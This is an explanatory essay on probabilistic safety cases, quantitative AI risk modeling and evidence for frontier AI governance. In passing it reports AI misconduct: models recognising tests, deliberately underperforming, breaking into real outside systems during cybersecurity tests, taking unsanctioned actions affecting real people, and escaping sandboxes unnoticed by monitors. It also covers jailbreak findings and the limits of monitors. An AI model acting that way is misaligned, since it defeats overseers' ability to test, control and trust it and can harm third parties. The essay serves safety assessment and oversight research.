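# Probabilistic Safety Cases and Risk-Based Governance of AI

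## What is a probabilistic safety case, and how does it differ from verification?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have written safety cases for decades, and since 2024 researchers, governments and AI companies have been working out how to write them for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. A probabilistic safety case adds numerical estimates of how likely serious harm is, how confident an assessor can be in the argument, or both. Verification, by contrast, means showing by proof, analysis or exhaustive checking that a system meets a stated specification. Critics of risk-based AI governance object that developers offer risk estimates where other industries would demand verification.

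### Risk, hazard and uncertainty

A statement of risk answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and how bad it would be. The formulation comes from two risk analysts, Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, who wrote it as a set of triplets,

$$R = \{(s_i, p_i, x_i)\}, \quad i = 1, \dots, N,$$

where $s_i$ is a scenario, $p_i$ its probability and $x_i$ the damage it would do. They disliked the common shorthand of "probability times consequence". A one-in-a-thousand chance of one death and a one-in-a-million chance of a thousand deaths have the same product, and they are clearly not the same thing. Kaplan and Garrick instead sort the scenarios by damage and add up the probabilities from the worst end. For every level of damage this gives the chance of at least that much, and the plot of it is a risk curve. A limit such as "less than one chance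 in ten million a year of 1,000 or more deaths" constrains one point on the curve.

A hazard is a source of danger, and harm is the damage that may result from it. In Kaplan and Garrick's example, the ocean is the same hazard to everyone who crosses it, but the risk is large in a rowboat and small aboard the liner Queen Elizabeth. An AI model's skill at troubleshooting virus experiments is a hazard. The risk also depends on who would use that skill, against whom, and what else would have to go right for them. This is why Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, object when developers present capability scores as measurements of risk.

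No list of scenarios is complete, so Kaplan and Garrick added a category for everything nobody has thought of and gave it a probability too. The evidence about that category is that nothing in it has happened yet. This evidence gets stronger with years of operation, so it carries some weight for reactors but little for a model released last month.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, distinguish uncertainty in the world, such as how many sensors will fail during a mission, from uncertainty about the world, such as whether the evidence for some property is conclusive. Engineers call the first kind aleatoric and the second epistemic. According to Touzet and colleagues, epistemic uncertainty is the main concern for advanced AI because there is little historical data, outside researchers often lack access to the models, and the developers themselves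 have a limited understanding of how their models work.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

*The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) divides a safety case into three elements: a claim that states the property in question, evidence about the system's design, construction and testing, and an argument that the evidence is enough to establish the claim. Older safety standards mostly listed the evidence to produce and left the reasoning unstated. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) adds a fourth element, the scope, which sets the conditions under which the argument holds. It also presumes that the system is unsafe until the developer shows otherwise.

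Their own sketch of an AI safety case makes a convenient small example. It concerns a model that anyone with a free online account can use, while an AI assistant flags suspicious activity to staff. The top-level claim is that the probability of the model causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below $10^{-7}$ a year, which is one in ten million. The evidence they list suits an argument of roughly this shape:

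| Subclaim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The developer knows which capabilities could lead to such an event. | A risk identification report, with external checks |
| A model below certain capability "red lines" could not cause one. | Consultation with named experts |
| This model is below every red line. | Test results, and a report from outside specialists who tried to draw out dangerous behavior |
| It will stay below them while the case is in force. | A forecast that allows for a year of better prompting and better supporting software |

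The subclaims depend on each other. A model can stay under every red line and still be dangerous if the experts put the lines in the wrong place, and no amount of further testing would reveal that. A safety case therefore needs an argument that explains how the subclaims together support the main claim, but this argument is easy to leave out. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, point to a published AI template in which the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument in between, so the reader has to guess why the test results are enough to support the claim.

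Rushby describes safety arguments as inductive, which means that even in a well-built case, the premises strongly support the conclusion but don't prove it. Reviewers therefore look for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim or a step in the argument. In the example, a defeater might be that the testers' prompts were cruder than the ones users will discover within a month.

### Four kinds of argument for AI

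The example is what *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) calls an inability argument, one of four categories of argument that an AI system will not cause a catastrophe. The other three are control, trustworthiness and deference.

An inability argument holds that the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even without safeguards. A red team, a group that plays the attacker, lists the strategies that users or the AI system itself might pursue. It then designs proxy tasks that any system able to carry out those strategies could also do. The system must fail these tasks even after the developer trains it specifically to do them. The argument also assumes that the system will not acquire the ability during deployment and that the red team was about as inventive as real attackers would be. Clymer and colleagues single out the second assumption as hard to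 justify, because no red team can think of every strategy.

In a control argument, the developer accepts that the system might be capable of causing a catastrophe if unrestricted, but argues that the measures around it, such as monitoring, would prevent one. The argument must hold on the assumption that the system or its users will try the best strategy available to them.

In a trustworthiness argument, the developer concedes that the system could cause a catastrophe but argues that it will not, because it reliably behaves as intended. But conditions in use differ from those in testing, and rare inputs may trigger behavior that no tester saw. A system might also behave well only while it waits for a good opportunity to misbehave. Finally, in a deference argument, AI advisors judge other AI systems to be safe, and people accept the judgment because they have grounds to think the advisors are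 at least as reliable as human experts.

Clymer and colleagues expected developers to move through the categories in this order as systems grow more powerful. The first move is already under way for biological misuse. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a survey of safety research priorities, reports that several developers' evaluations no longer rule out "high" risks of that kind. These developers cannot show that their models are below every red line, so they need an argument about safeguards or behavior instead. Arguments about behavior have become harder to support because some models now recognize when they are being tested. The survey cites the testing organization Apollo Research, which found so much of this awareness in Anthropic's Claude 4.6 that it concluded its tests could not give reliable evidence of the model's alignment.

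### A probability inside the claim, or outside it

A probability can be part of a safety claim, as in "the yearly chance of harm X is below Y", or it can express confidence in the claim as a whole, as in "we are 95% confident that the claim is true". Bloomfield and Rushby call these internal and external assessment, respectively. The two are easy to confuse, partly because both are percentages and partly because people use the word "risk" for either.

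An internal probability describes how often something would happen, or how likely it is in a given period. Clymer and colleagues include one in their definition of a safety case, which requires the chance of catastrophe during a deployment window to be below a threshold such as 0.1%. An external probability is the assessor's confidence that a claim is true. It can apply to claims that contain no number, such as "the software is correct".

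A case may use both a probability within a claim and a degree of confidence in that claim. In Buhl and colleagues' sketch, the top-level claim includes the $10^{-7}$, and the developer also explains how confident it is in each claim. Kaplan and Garrick combined the two in 1981, with statements of the form "we are 90% confident that the frequency is not larger than" some value.

A very small probability in a safety claim gives little assurance unless confidence in the claim is very high. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that the yearly chance of a disaster is below $10^{-7}$, but thinks it could be as high as $10^{-3}$ if the claim is wrong. Using the pessimistic figure, the overall probability of disaster is about $0.05 \times 10^{-3}$, or $5 \times 10^{-5}$ a year. That is 500 times the limit in the claim, and almost all of it comes from the 5% doubt about the argument.

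When the top-level claim includes a probability, Bloomfield and Rushby expect the lower claims and the evidence to include probabilities too, along with a theory for deriving the top-level probability from them. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues, which they offer only as an illustration and do not claim is sound, has neither. Its red lines and test results might persuade a reader that the model is too weak to do great harm, but the sketch does not show how to derive the figure of one in ten million from them. That would require a risk model, which maps the steps from hazard to harm and gives each a probability.

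Assigning probabilities to a safety case does not make up for a weak argument. Bloomfield and Rushby want assessors to check the logic first, then look for defeaters (reasons the argument might be wrong), and only then quantify the remaining doubt. How to combine confidence across many claims is a separate problem. Their cautionary example is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, where engineers had serious worries about seals in cold weather while managers relied on risk figures that understated the uncertainty.

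### Verification and estimation

Estimation measures how likely a system is to cause harm, while verification checks whether it meets its specification. Successful verification covers every case within the specification, including cases no tester would have tried, but it does not show that the specification is right. Rushby wrote in 2015 that no serious airplane incident had been traced to faulty software, though some had been traced to faulty requirements. In those incidents, the software did what its specification required, but the specification was wrong.

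Aviation relies on both methods. Under US guidance, the worse an aircraft system failure would be, the less probable it must be. Catastrophic failures must be so unlikely that nobody expects one during the operational life of all airplanes of a type. For software, developers follow the DO-178C guidelines, which set out up to 71 objectives. They must show that the system's requirements carry through to the software requirements and the running code, and that the code does nothing unintended. Aviation engineers also count reviews and tests as verification, though these are seldom exhaustive. Touzet and colleagues found a similar mixture in all five sectors they compared, including nuclear power and finance. These sectors use deterministic guarantees against events that must not happen and probabilistic assessment for the wider range of risks.

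A system that has been formally verified, meaning verified by mathematical proof, still needs a safety case, because someone has to argue that the proven property is the one that matters for safety. Rushby (2016) classes formal verification as evidence within a safety case in his lecture slides.

This kind of checking is very hard to apply to a trained neural network. The network's behavior depends on billions or trillions of numbers, which training adjusts until the outputs fit the data. No engineer writes the line of code that decides how the model will answer a question about toxins, so a reviewer can't trace a safety requirement to the part that fulfills it. Touzet and colleagues describe such models as "grown" and note that developers have no complete blueprint of the internal logic. A proof would also need an exact specification, and a requirement like "never gives useful help to a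 poisoner" is far from exact.

The remaining option is mostly testing, which can show that a dangerous behavior exists much more easily than it can show that the behavior does not. According to Singapore AISI, the worst behavior that testers find is only a lower bound on the worst the model could do. In 2024 the UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI, now the AI Security Institute) judged it unclear whether formal proofs could scale to frontier models at all. Guarantees for individual components are a more modest aim.

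### From reactors to frontier AI

Quantified risk and the safety case developed separately, though both have roots in nuclear power. In 1972 Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, proposed to the US Atomic Energy Commission that he estimate the chance of a major reactor accident by adding up the probabilities of many chains of component failures. His method was the fault tree, a diagram that works back from an accident to the combinations of failures that could produce it. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* reports that the idea persuaded but troubled Stephen Hanauer, a Commission adviser. The resulting Reactor Safety Study of 1975, also known as WASH-1400, was the first full-scope probabilistic risk assessment.

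*The Reactor Safety Study*, an account by Thomas Wellock, historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, published by the agency, describes the study's poor reception. Officials had hoped the study would convince the public that accidents were very unlikely. The data were thin, but the executive summary presented the low probabilities with unwarranted confidence. A review led by the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method but criticized the summary for ignoring the uncertainty, and the Commission disavowed the summary. The accident at Three Mile Island happened two months later. It involved a small coolant leak and operator error, both of which the study had identified as significant contributors to the risk of a meltdown. According to Wellock, risk assessment slowly returned to favor as a way to make reactors safer, once there was no longer pressure to prove that they were safe.

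British nuclear engineers began writing safety cases after the Windscale fire in 1957, and a 1965 law made them compulsory. These early cases were narratives about a design. According to Rushby, engineers added explicit arguments in the late 1970s, when Britain was considering an American type of reactor with a computer-based shutdown system and they found no good way to fit computers into the narrative. The offshore oil industry adopted safety cases after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Within a decade of that change, reportable offshore accidents in the UK had fallen by more than 75%. The drop is encouraging, but it does not show how much the method contributed, and Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence overall that safety cases work.

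Clymer and colleagues, in March 2024, and Buhl and colleagues, in October 2024, proposed frameworks for applying safety cases to frontier AI. AISI began a research program on safety cases the same year, and noted that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both included something similar in their plans for more capable models. Safety engineers have had some reservations. Feakins and colleagues object that AI safety cases mostly justify a release after the model is finished, whereas a traditional safety case starts with the design and continues until the system is retired. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe to deploy because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that tests are only one part of the case for it.

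Some proposals would give the estimates legal force. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which outside assessors estimate the risk each company poses and the government caps it. The forecasters judge that this regime would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%.

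## How is a possible AI harm turned into a probability?

Analysts turn a possible harm into a number by writing down the steps that lead to it, estimating each one and combining the estimates. The sketch of a safety case with a limit of one in ten million was not based on such a risk model. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), from the research organization SaferAI, describes a six-step method for building one that borrows heavily from nuclear power and finance. Touzet and colleagues, also at SaferAI, explain that analysts need both the scenario and the numbers, because a scenario alone cannot settle a trade-off and people who estimate without one tend to quantify whatever they have data on.

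### The basic calculation

At the core of the method is one multiplication. For an attack that people carry out with the help of AI,

$$\text{expected yearly damage} = N \times A \times P \times D,$$

where $N$ is the number of groups that try, $A$ the attempts each group makes in a year, $P$ the chance that an attempt succeeds and $D$ the damage from a success. The numbers below are invented.

| | Without AI | With AI |
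|---|---|---|
| Groups | 10 | 15 |
| Attempts per group per year | 4 | 6 |
| Chance of success | 5% | 8% |
| Damage per success | 2 million dollars | 2 million dollars |
| Expected yearly damage | 4 million dollars | 14.4 million dollars |

On average, the groups make 40 attempts a year without AI and succeed twice. With AI, they make 90 attempts and succeed 7.2 times. The expected damage is 3.6 times as high, although no single factor rose by more than 60%. Uplift is this increase in an actor's chance or scale of success from using an AI system.

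The expected number of successes can differ from the probability of at least one. If the 40 attempts in a year without AI are independent and each has a 5% chance of success, the expected number is 2, while the probability of at least one success is $1 - 0.95^{40}$, or about 87%. For rare catastrophes, the two values are nearly equal. With 40 attempts a year and a one-in-a-million chance of success for each, the expected number of successes is 0.00004 a year, and the probability of at least one is practically the same.

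### From a scenario to a distribution

The first step is to choose scenarios. Murray and colleagues describe an attack by who carries it out, whom it hits and what method it uses. In cybersecurity, existing lists of attackers, economic sectors and attack types yield 560 combinations. They keep attacks with a historical record, drop implausible ones, such as hobbyists breaking into well-guarded defense targets, and favor those where AI should make a difference. This selection leans toward familiar attacks. They think that may be justified over 12 months, because entirely new kinds of attack are probably a small part of the total in that time.

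Next, the team breaks each scenario into the four factors above and splits the chance of success into stages until an expert could reasonably estimate each one. It leaves out anything that would help an attacker but isn't necessary, because multiplying the stages' probabilities assumes that every stage is required.

The third step is to estimate a baseline, the level of risk when attackers get no real benefit from AI. The estimate draws on incident reports, historical frequencies and case studies, and a specialist reviews each scenario. To test whether reviewers would notice bad numbers, the team sent one reviewer twelve probabilities, three of which it had falsified along with their supporting reasons. The reviewer disputed all three, which suggests that this reviewer was paying attention, but the team tested only one person.

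In the fourth step, the team looks for measurements of AI systems that could inform the estimates. It considered red-team exercises, incident reports and trials comparing people working with and without AI, but chose benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, because they are cheap and testers can repeat them on every new model. How well benchmarks predict real harm is a separate problem. The team ranks a benchmark's tasks by difficulty, selects about five, and pairs each factor in the risk model with the benchmark whose tasks resemble it most.

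No dataset shows how many more attacks succeed once a model can solve a given task. The fifth step therefore relies on expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probability estimates from specialists. The experts estimate how likely a criminal group with full access to an AI model is to complete a given stage of an attack, if a given task is the hardest the model can solve. "Can solve" means succeeding more than nine times out of ten. For every combination of factor and task, each expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and a confidence that the truth lies between the extremes. The experts answer alone, discuss their reasons as a group, and then answer again. A single scenario can take up to a month of part-time work.

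The last step turns these answers into probability distributions. The team uses the Beta distribution for probabilities, which covers the range from 0 to 1. It has two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and its mean is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. Beta(2, 38) and Beta(20, 380) both have a mean of 5%, but their standard deviations are about 3.4 and 1.1 percentage points, so the first might represent a hesitant expert's answer and the second a confident expert's.

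Numbers of attackers and sums of money can exceed 1, so the team models them with PERT, a Beta distribution stretched to run from a lowest value $a$ to a highest value $b$, with a peak at $m$ and a mean of $(a+4m+b)/6$. If the damage per success in the invented example is most likely 2 million dollars but could be anything from 1 to 9 million, the mean is 3 million, and the expected yearly damage without AI rises from 4 to 6 million. Experts tend to report the value they think most likely, so multiplying their best guesses can understate a risk that has a long upper tail.

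A computer then runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which calculates the result many thousands of times with randomly drawn inputs. Each time, it picks one expert, draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions and multiplies the values. Using one expert per run keeps a pessimist's high estimates from being offset by an optimist's low ones, which preserves the extreme results.

The output is a range of values for expected yearly damage, which reflects how unsure the experts are about the average year, not how much damage varies from year to year. The method can support a statement such as "we are 90% confident that expected yearly damage exceeds a billion dollars". It does not directly give the chance of a year with 50 billion dollars of damage, which a point on Kaplan and Garrick's risk curve would give. Safety cases about catastrophes are concerned entirely with rare, enormous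 losses. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they probably underestimate risks dominated by such losses, and they recommend modeling those risks separately.

### Nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine scenarios, ranging from an amateur's phishing campaign to espionage by a leading state agency. It measures harm in dollars and takes the stages of an attack from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' behavior into 14 broad tactics. It assumes that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI model and that defenders do not adapt.

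The team chose two of two dozen cybersecurity benchmarks. Cybench consists of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench of 40 real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards. For each scenario, the team compared the baseline with two levels of AI. One was the state of the art in October 2025, when the best scores the team used were 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. The other was a hypothetical system that could reliably do all the tasks in both benchmarks. The benchmarks sometimes matched the factors only loosely. For ransom negotiations, for example, the closest available evidence was a set of cryptography puzzles.

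The team asked 43 cybersecurity experts to take part, and nine agreed. Each had to make 50 estimates per round for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. For the other eight scenarios, the team simulated experts by instructing the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different cybersecurity specialists. One human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

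In the ransomware baseline, ten groups each make 200 attempts a year, 6.4% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim about $0.8 million, so the total cost is about $102 million a year. The simulated experts' estimates for the same scenario with AI are below, each given as the most likely value with the 5th to 95th percentile range in brackets.

| | State of the art, October 2025 | Both benchmarks mastered |
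|---|---|---|
| Groups | 12 (4 to 58) | 18 (5 to 64) |
| Attempts per group per year | 215 (71 to 588) | 250 (72 to 712) |
| Chance of success | 1.6% (0.4% to 15%) | 4.4% (1.3% to 18%) |
| Expected yearly damage, in millions of dollars | 103 (9 to 1,749) | 196 (30 to 2,910) |

The 103 million and the baseline's 102 million are different kinds of estimate, so their closeness doesn't show that AI made no difference. The baseline is a product of best guesses, while the 103 million is the peak of a skewed distribution whose mean is higher. The ranges are more informative. With the AI of October 2025, the top of the range for yearly damage is about 200 times the bottom.

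Murray and colleagues found that expected damage was higher with 2025 AI than without it in seven of the nine scenarios, and higher still once the AI mastered both benchmarks. Amateur phishing showed the largest increase from 2025 AI. None of the four factors accounted for most of the increase in every scenario, and the number of attempts per group was never the largest contributor.

The team divided an increase among the factors by comparing the logarithms of their growth. In the invented example, the numbers of groups and attempts each grew by a factor of 1.5 and the success rate by a factor of 1.6, so the success rate accounts for about 37% of the uplift ($\ln 1.6 / \ln 3.6$) and each of the other two for about 32%.

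In two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, expected damage fell when attackers used 2025 AI. The experts, simulated by a language model, reasoned that the tools of the time would mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But they also gave narrower and more symmetric ranges than the baseline had, which lowers the mean of a skewed estimate, so part of the fall is an artifact of how the model answers.

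The human panel also estimated the ransomware scenario, so its estimates can be compared with those of the simulated experts. The two groups' probabilities differed by 6% on average and never by more than 15%. The simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by as much as 70%. Multiplying such estimates compounds the error. If three factors were each 70% lower, their product would be 97% lower. The human experts' estimates of uplift in total risk could be more than ten times those of the simulated experts. Eight of the nine models rely only on simulated experts, so their totals may be much too low.

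*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 specialists, raises the further concern that using one AI system to estimate the danger of another is circular. A more capable model might also skew its answers.

The human experts' estimates had problems too. One expert estimated that a factor would be a third of its baseline value with AI, apparently having ignored the baseline. Another gave the same answer however hard the benchmark task was. The team also checked whether experts stated wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average, as one might expect if they knew that colleagues disagreed. The correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 among the nine experts, with a mean of 0.38, so some allowed for disagreement and others hardly did. The experts disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities, and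 their disagreement about quantities grew with the difficulty of the task.

The authors advise against basing decisions on their exact figures, which they consider more useful for comparing risks and setting priorities. This advice seems right, given the 200-fold range and the gap between human and simulated experts.

### Trees and networks

Murray and colleagues arrange the stages of an attack much like a fault tree, working back from the harm. Where an attacker must complete every stage, an AND gate multiplies the probabilities. Where any one of several routes is enough, an OR gate gives the chance that at least one works. For two independent routes this is

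$$P(A \text{ or } B) = P(A) + P(B) - P(A)P(B).$$

With invented chances of 30% and 20%, the AND gate gives 6% and the OR gate 44%.

An event tree runs the other way, from a starting event to its possible outcomes. Suppose a user asks an AI model for dangerous help. In this example, also with invented numbers, the model refuses 90% of such requests, and a monitoring system catches 80% of its answers to the rest. The tree has three endings: the model refuses (90%), the monitor catches the answer (8%), or the user gets the help (2%). An analyst would use a fault tree to work out how a particular harm could happen, and an event tree for what might follow from a particular failure.

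Both kinds of tree work best when engineers can list the ways a system may fail. Jackson and colleagues consider this approach a poor fit for language models, whose reasoning is opaque and whose errors may not be visible in their output.

A Bayesian network is more flexible. It is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, and each variable has a table of probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. Analysts can combine test results, incident data and expert opinion in the network, and a change to any of these updates everything that depends on it. Murray and colleagues use a simple version in which arrows lead from the benchmark score at the top to the factors, so a new score changes the whole estimate.

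*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) uses the same tool to represent the many variables that together determine how serious a type of threat becomes, rather than to follow one chain of attack. Its case study is phishing. The network includes defensive measures as separate variables, so it can show what happens when defense improves along with attack. The output is the probability that a threat crosses a preset limit, which could then trigger an audit or a pause in deployment.

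The arrows in a standard Bayesian network cannot form a loop, so the network cannot show attackers and defenders reacting to each other in turn. Its probability tables also grow quickly with each added cause. A variable with three yes-or-no causes needs probabilities for 8 combinations, while one with ten needs them for 1,024, and there may be little data for any given combination.

### When steps succeed or fail together

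Suppose an attack has four stages and half of all attackers succeed at each one. If success at each stage is independent of success at the others, $0.5^4$, or 6.25%, of attackers complete the attack. If the same half succeeds at every stage, 50% do. The second figure is eight times the first, even though the probability for each stage is the same.

Real cases probably fall in between. If half the attackers are skilled and have a 90% chance of passing each stage, while the rest have a 10% chance, the average across all attackers is 50% at every stage. But anyone who passes the first stage is probably skilled, so the chance of passing the second is 82%, then 89% for the third and 90% for the fourth. Multiplying all four chances, including the 50% for the first stage, gives about 33%, roughly five times the estimate that assumes the stages are independent. In a Bayesian network, skill would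 be a variable with an arrow to each stage.

For this reason, Murray and colleagues ask experts how likely a stage is to succeed given that the attacker has completed the one before. If the answers take all earlier successes into account, multiplying them is exactly right:

$$P(s_1, s_2, s_3, s_4) = P(s_1)\,P(s_2 \mid s_1)\,P(s_3 \mid s_1, s_2)\,P(s_4 \mid s_1, s_2, s_3).$$

But experts have to answer the question as asked. An expert who pictures an average attacker at every stage will say 50% four times, and multiplying these gives 6.25%.

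The same mistake can make safeguards look better than they are. If three safeguards each miss 10% of attacks, a developer who assumes independence will conclude that only one attack in a thousand gets past all three. But if all three miss the same attacks, one in ten gets through.

Dependence between the larger factors is harder to handle. If an attack becomes more likely to work, more groups will probably try it, but the SaferAI models do not include this connection. Analysts could add it with a copula, a mathematical function that links separate distributions, and Touzet and colleagues include copulas among the tools worth adapting to AI. However, each connection needs its own estimate, and the number of possible pairs rises from 10 with five factors to 45 with ten. Jackson and colleagues say that most current models assume independence, and they think this is rarely justified because AI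 abilities tend to improve together.

If testers underestimate what a model can do, because they tried too little or because the model deliberately underperformed, the estimates based on their tests will be too low in every scenario. Murray and colleagues expect this possibility to matter more than any other parameter once analysts include it. Modeling more scenarios would not average out the error, because it has the same cause in all of them.

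### Asking experts for the final number

Another way to get a probability is to ask people directly how likely the harm is. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters to estimate the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The participants then revised their estimates for several hypothetical AI capabilities and various safeguards.

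The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3% a year. The estimate rose fivefold, to 1.5%, assuming language models had gained several capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory problems. Because each such epidemic would kill at least 100,000 people, the increase of 1.2 percentage points amounts to at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year.

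These are opinions about an event with very little history, so they are hard to check. A later exercise tested the forecasters on a question whose answer would be known within months. Active Site, a research group, ran a randomized trial in mid-2025 of how access to language models affects people's laboratory skills. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* reports that superforecasters, generalists with exceptional track records, predicted the results more accurately than specialists in biosecurity or virology. After seeing the results, most participants slightly lowered their forecasts of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Their forecasts also moved closer together after they saw one another's. This agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because people who share information may converge on a wrong answer.

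The forecasters also thought that if a future repeat of the trial found that AI made participants five times as successful, this result would accompany a doubling of the risk of an outbreak. If the risk were a simple product with laboratory skill as one factor, a fivefold rise in skill would also raise the risk fivefold. The forecasters evidently expected much of the gain in the laboratory not to carry over to the risk of an outbreak, perhaps because other obstacles would remain or because the volunteers differ from real attackers.

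There is a dispute over whether it is better to break a risk into parts. Murray and colleagues favor doing so, arguing that narrow questions are easier to answer and that the finished model shows which step matters most. The model also shows where experts disagree. Two people who give 1% and 10% for the same disaster may differ about a single stage or may be imagining different attacks, and the totals alone would not show which.

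However, when the question is split, experts have to name particular routes to harm, and they will miss some. They often know how things usually turn out without being able to list every route. A direct forecast can also allow for reactions that a fixed chain leaves out, such as criminals taking up an attack because it has become profitable, or companies spending more on defense after heavy losses. Several participants in the workshop described by Jackson and colleagues doubted that more detailed models were worth building with the data now available, because the added detail could make poorly grounded numbers look precise.

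At least one study, *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), has used both methods. It concerns malicious programs that spread by themselves and destroy data. The researchers built a model from attackers' capability, their willingness to attack and the resulting damage, and also surveyed cybersecurity experts and forecasters. The model and the survey both assumed that AI lets a quarter of moderately skilled attackers develop elite-quality attack tools.

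Together, the model and the survey pointed to billions of dollars in extra damage a year. In the survey, the median probability of at least one worm attack costing 10 billion dollars or more in 2026 roughly tripled, and expected yearly damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions. The survey respondents had an interim version of the report, so the two methods support each other less than independent methods would. GovAI also notes that it ran the survey in 2025, before Anthropic released Claude Mythos.

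None of these studies scored decomposed and direct estimates against the same real outcome, so the dispute remains open. To make progress, Murray and colleagues propose publishing a risk model's predictions before a trial of AI assistance and comparing them with the result. Such trials can test individual steps, but not the chance of a catastrophe.

Jackson and colleagues prefer to keep several imperfect models and compare them. If models with different assumptions agree that one safeguard reduces risk more than another, a decision-maker can act on that ranking even when the models' estimates of total risk differ widely. Showing that risk is below a limit is harder because it requires an upper bound. The sum of a few modeled scenarios is closer to a lower bound, since it leaves out every route to harm that nobody modeled.

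## What can tests and incidents show about rare disasters?

A long record of tests or use without a failure can put an upper bound on risk, showing that failures happen less than once in several thousand or several million uses. Claims about catastrophes involve much smaller probabilities, so the rest of the assurance has to come from reasons to believe that the system has no dangerous faults, and for AI those reasons are weak.

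### What each kind of evidence measures

Capability benchmarks measure whether a model can do a set of tasks under the testers' conditions. They don't measure whether anyone would use that ability to do harm, or what else an attacker would need. A score can also understate the ability. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) that a frontier system's capabilities depend on context, prompting and the tools around it, so a test with one setup does not show what the same model could do with another.

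Uplift trials measure something closer to real harm. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without an AI model, as Active Site did in its laboratory trial, and compare how many in each group complete the task. Because assignment is random, a large difference between the groups probably comes from the model. But the participants are volunteers rather than attackers, the tasks have to be harmless substitutes, and newer models may be released before the results are published.

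Such trials also need many participants. If 5% succeed without AI and 10% with it, researchers need about 430 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With 75 people in each group, they would probably miss it, even though the model had doubled the success rate.

Red-teaming and incident records give the most direct evidence, because both can show the system itself doing something harmful. A red team tries to cause failures, so it can show that a failure is possible and how much effort it takes, but not how often it would happen in ordinary use, which the team's attempts don't resemble. In December 2025, AISI reported how long its red-teamers took to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules. The time rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase, according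 to the UK government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Every system AISI tested was still vulnerable to some kind of bypass.

Incident records cover actual harm and near misses, but they omit those that nobody noticed. Estimating a rate also requires counting the occasions on which an incident could have occurred. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) is unusual in giving such counts. The company looked for cases in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions given to the models described the test environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

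A first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents. It missed a set of transcripts that also had internet access, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. The reviewer was also a Claude model, so it may share blind spots with the models it was checking.

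Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is one per 120 million, but many of those transcripts came from tests that had nothing to do with hacking. In the first search, which covered only cybersecurity tests where Anthropic believed the model could have reached the internet, the rate was one per 47,000. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in AISI's own test of Claude Mythos 5, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs, or about one in five. The testers had deliberately enabled internet access, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. The events are not quite of the same kind, but most of the 25-million-fold gap between the highest and lowest rates comes from what each rate counts as an opportunity for an incident.

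Monitoring tracks a system in use, so it covers the real mix of tasks. Developers often have a second AI model review the first one's actions, its written reasoning or both. The record contains only what the monitor detects, and AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) on monitoring warns that the effectiveness and limits of many techniques are poorly understood.

To test how much a monitor can miss, AISI had models try to escape a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what a model can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by a pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. These figures come from 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research. The 45% excludes runs in which the model refused to try, which were 64%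 of the total, so the model escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions.

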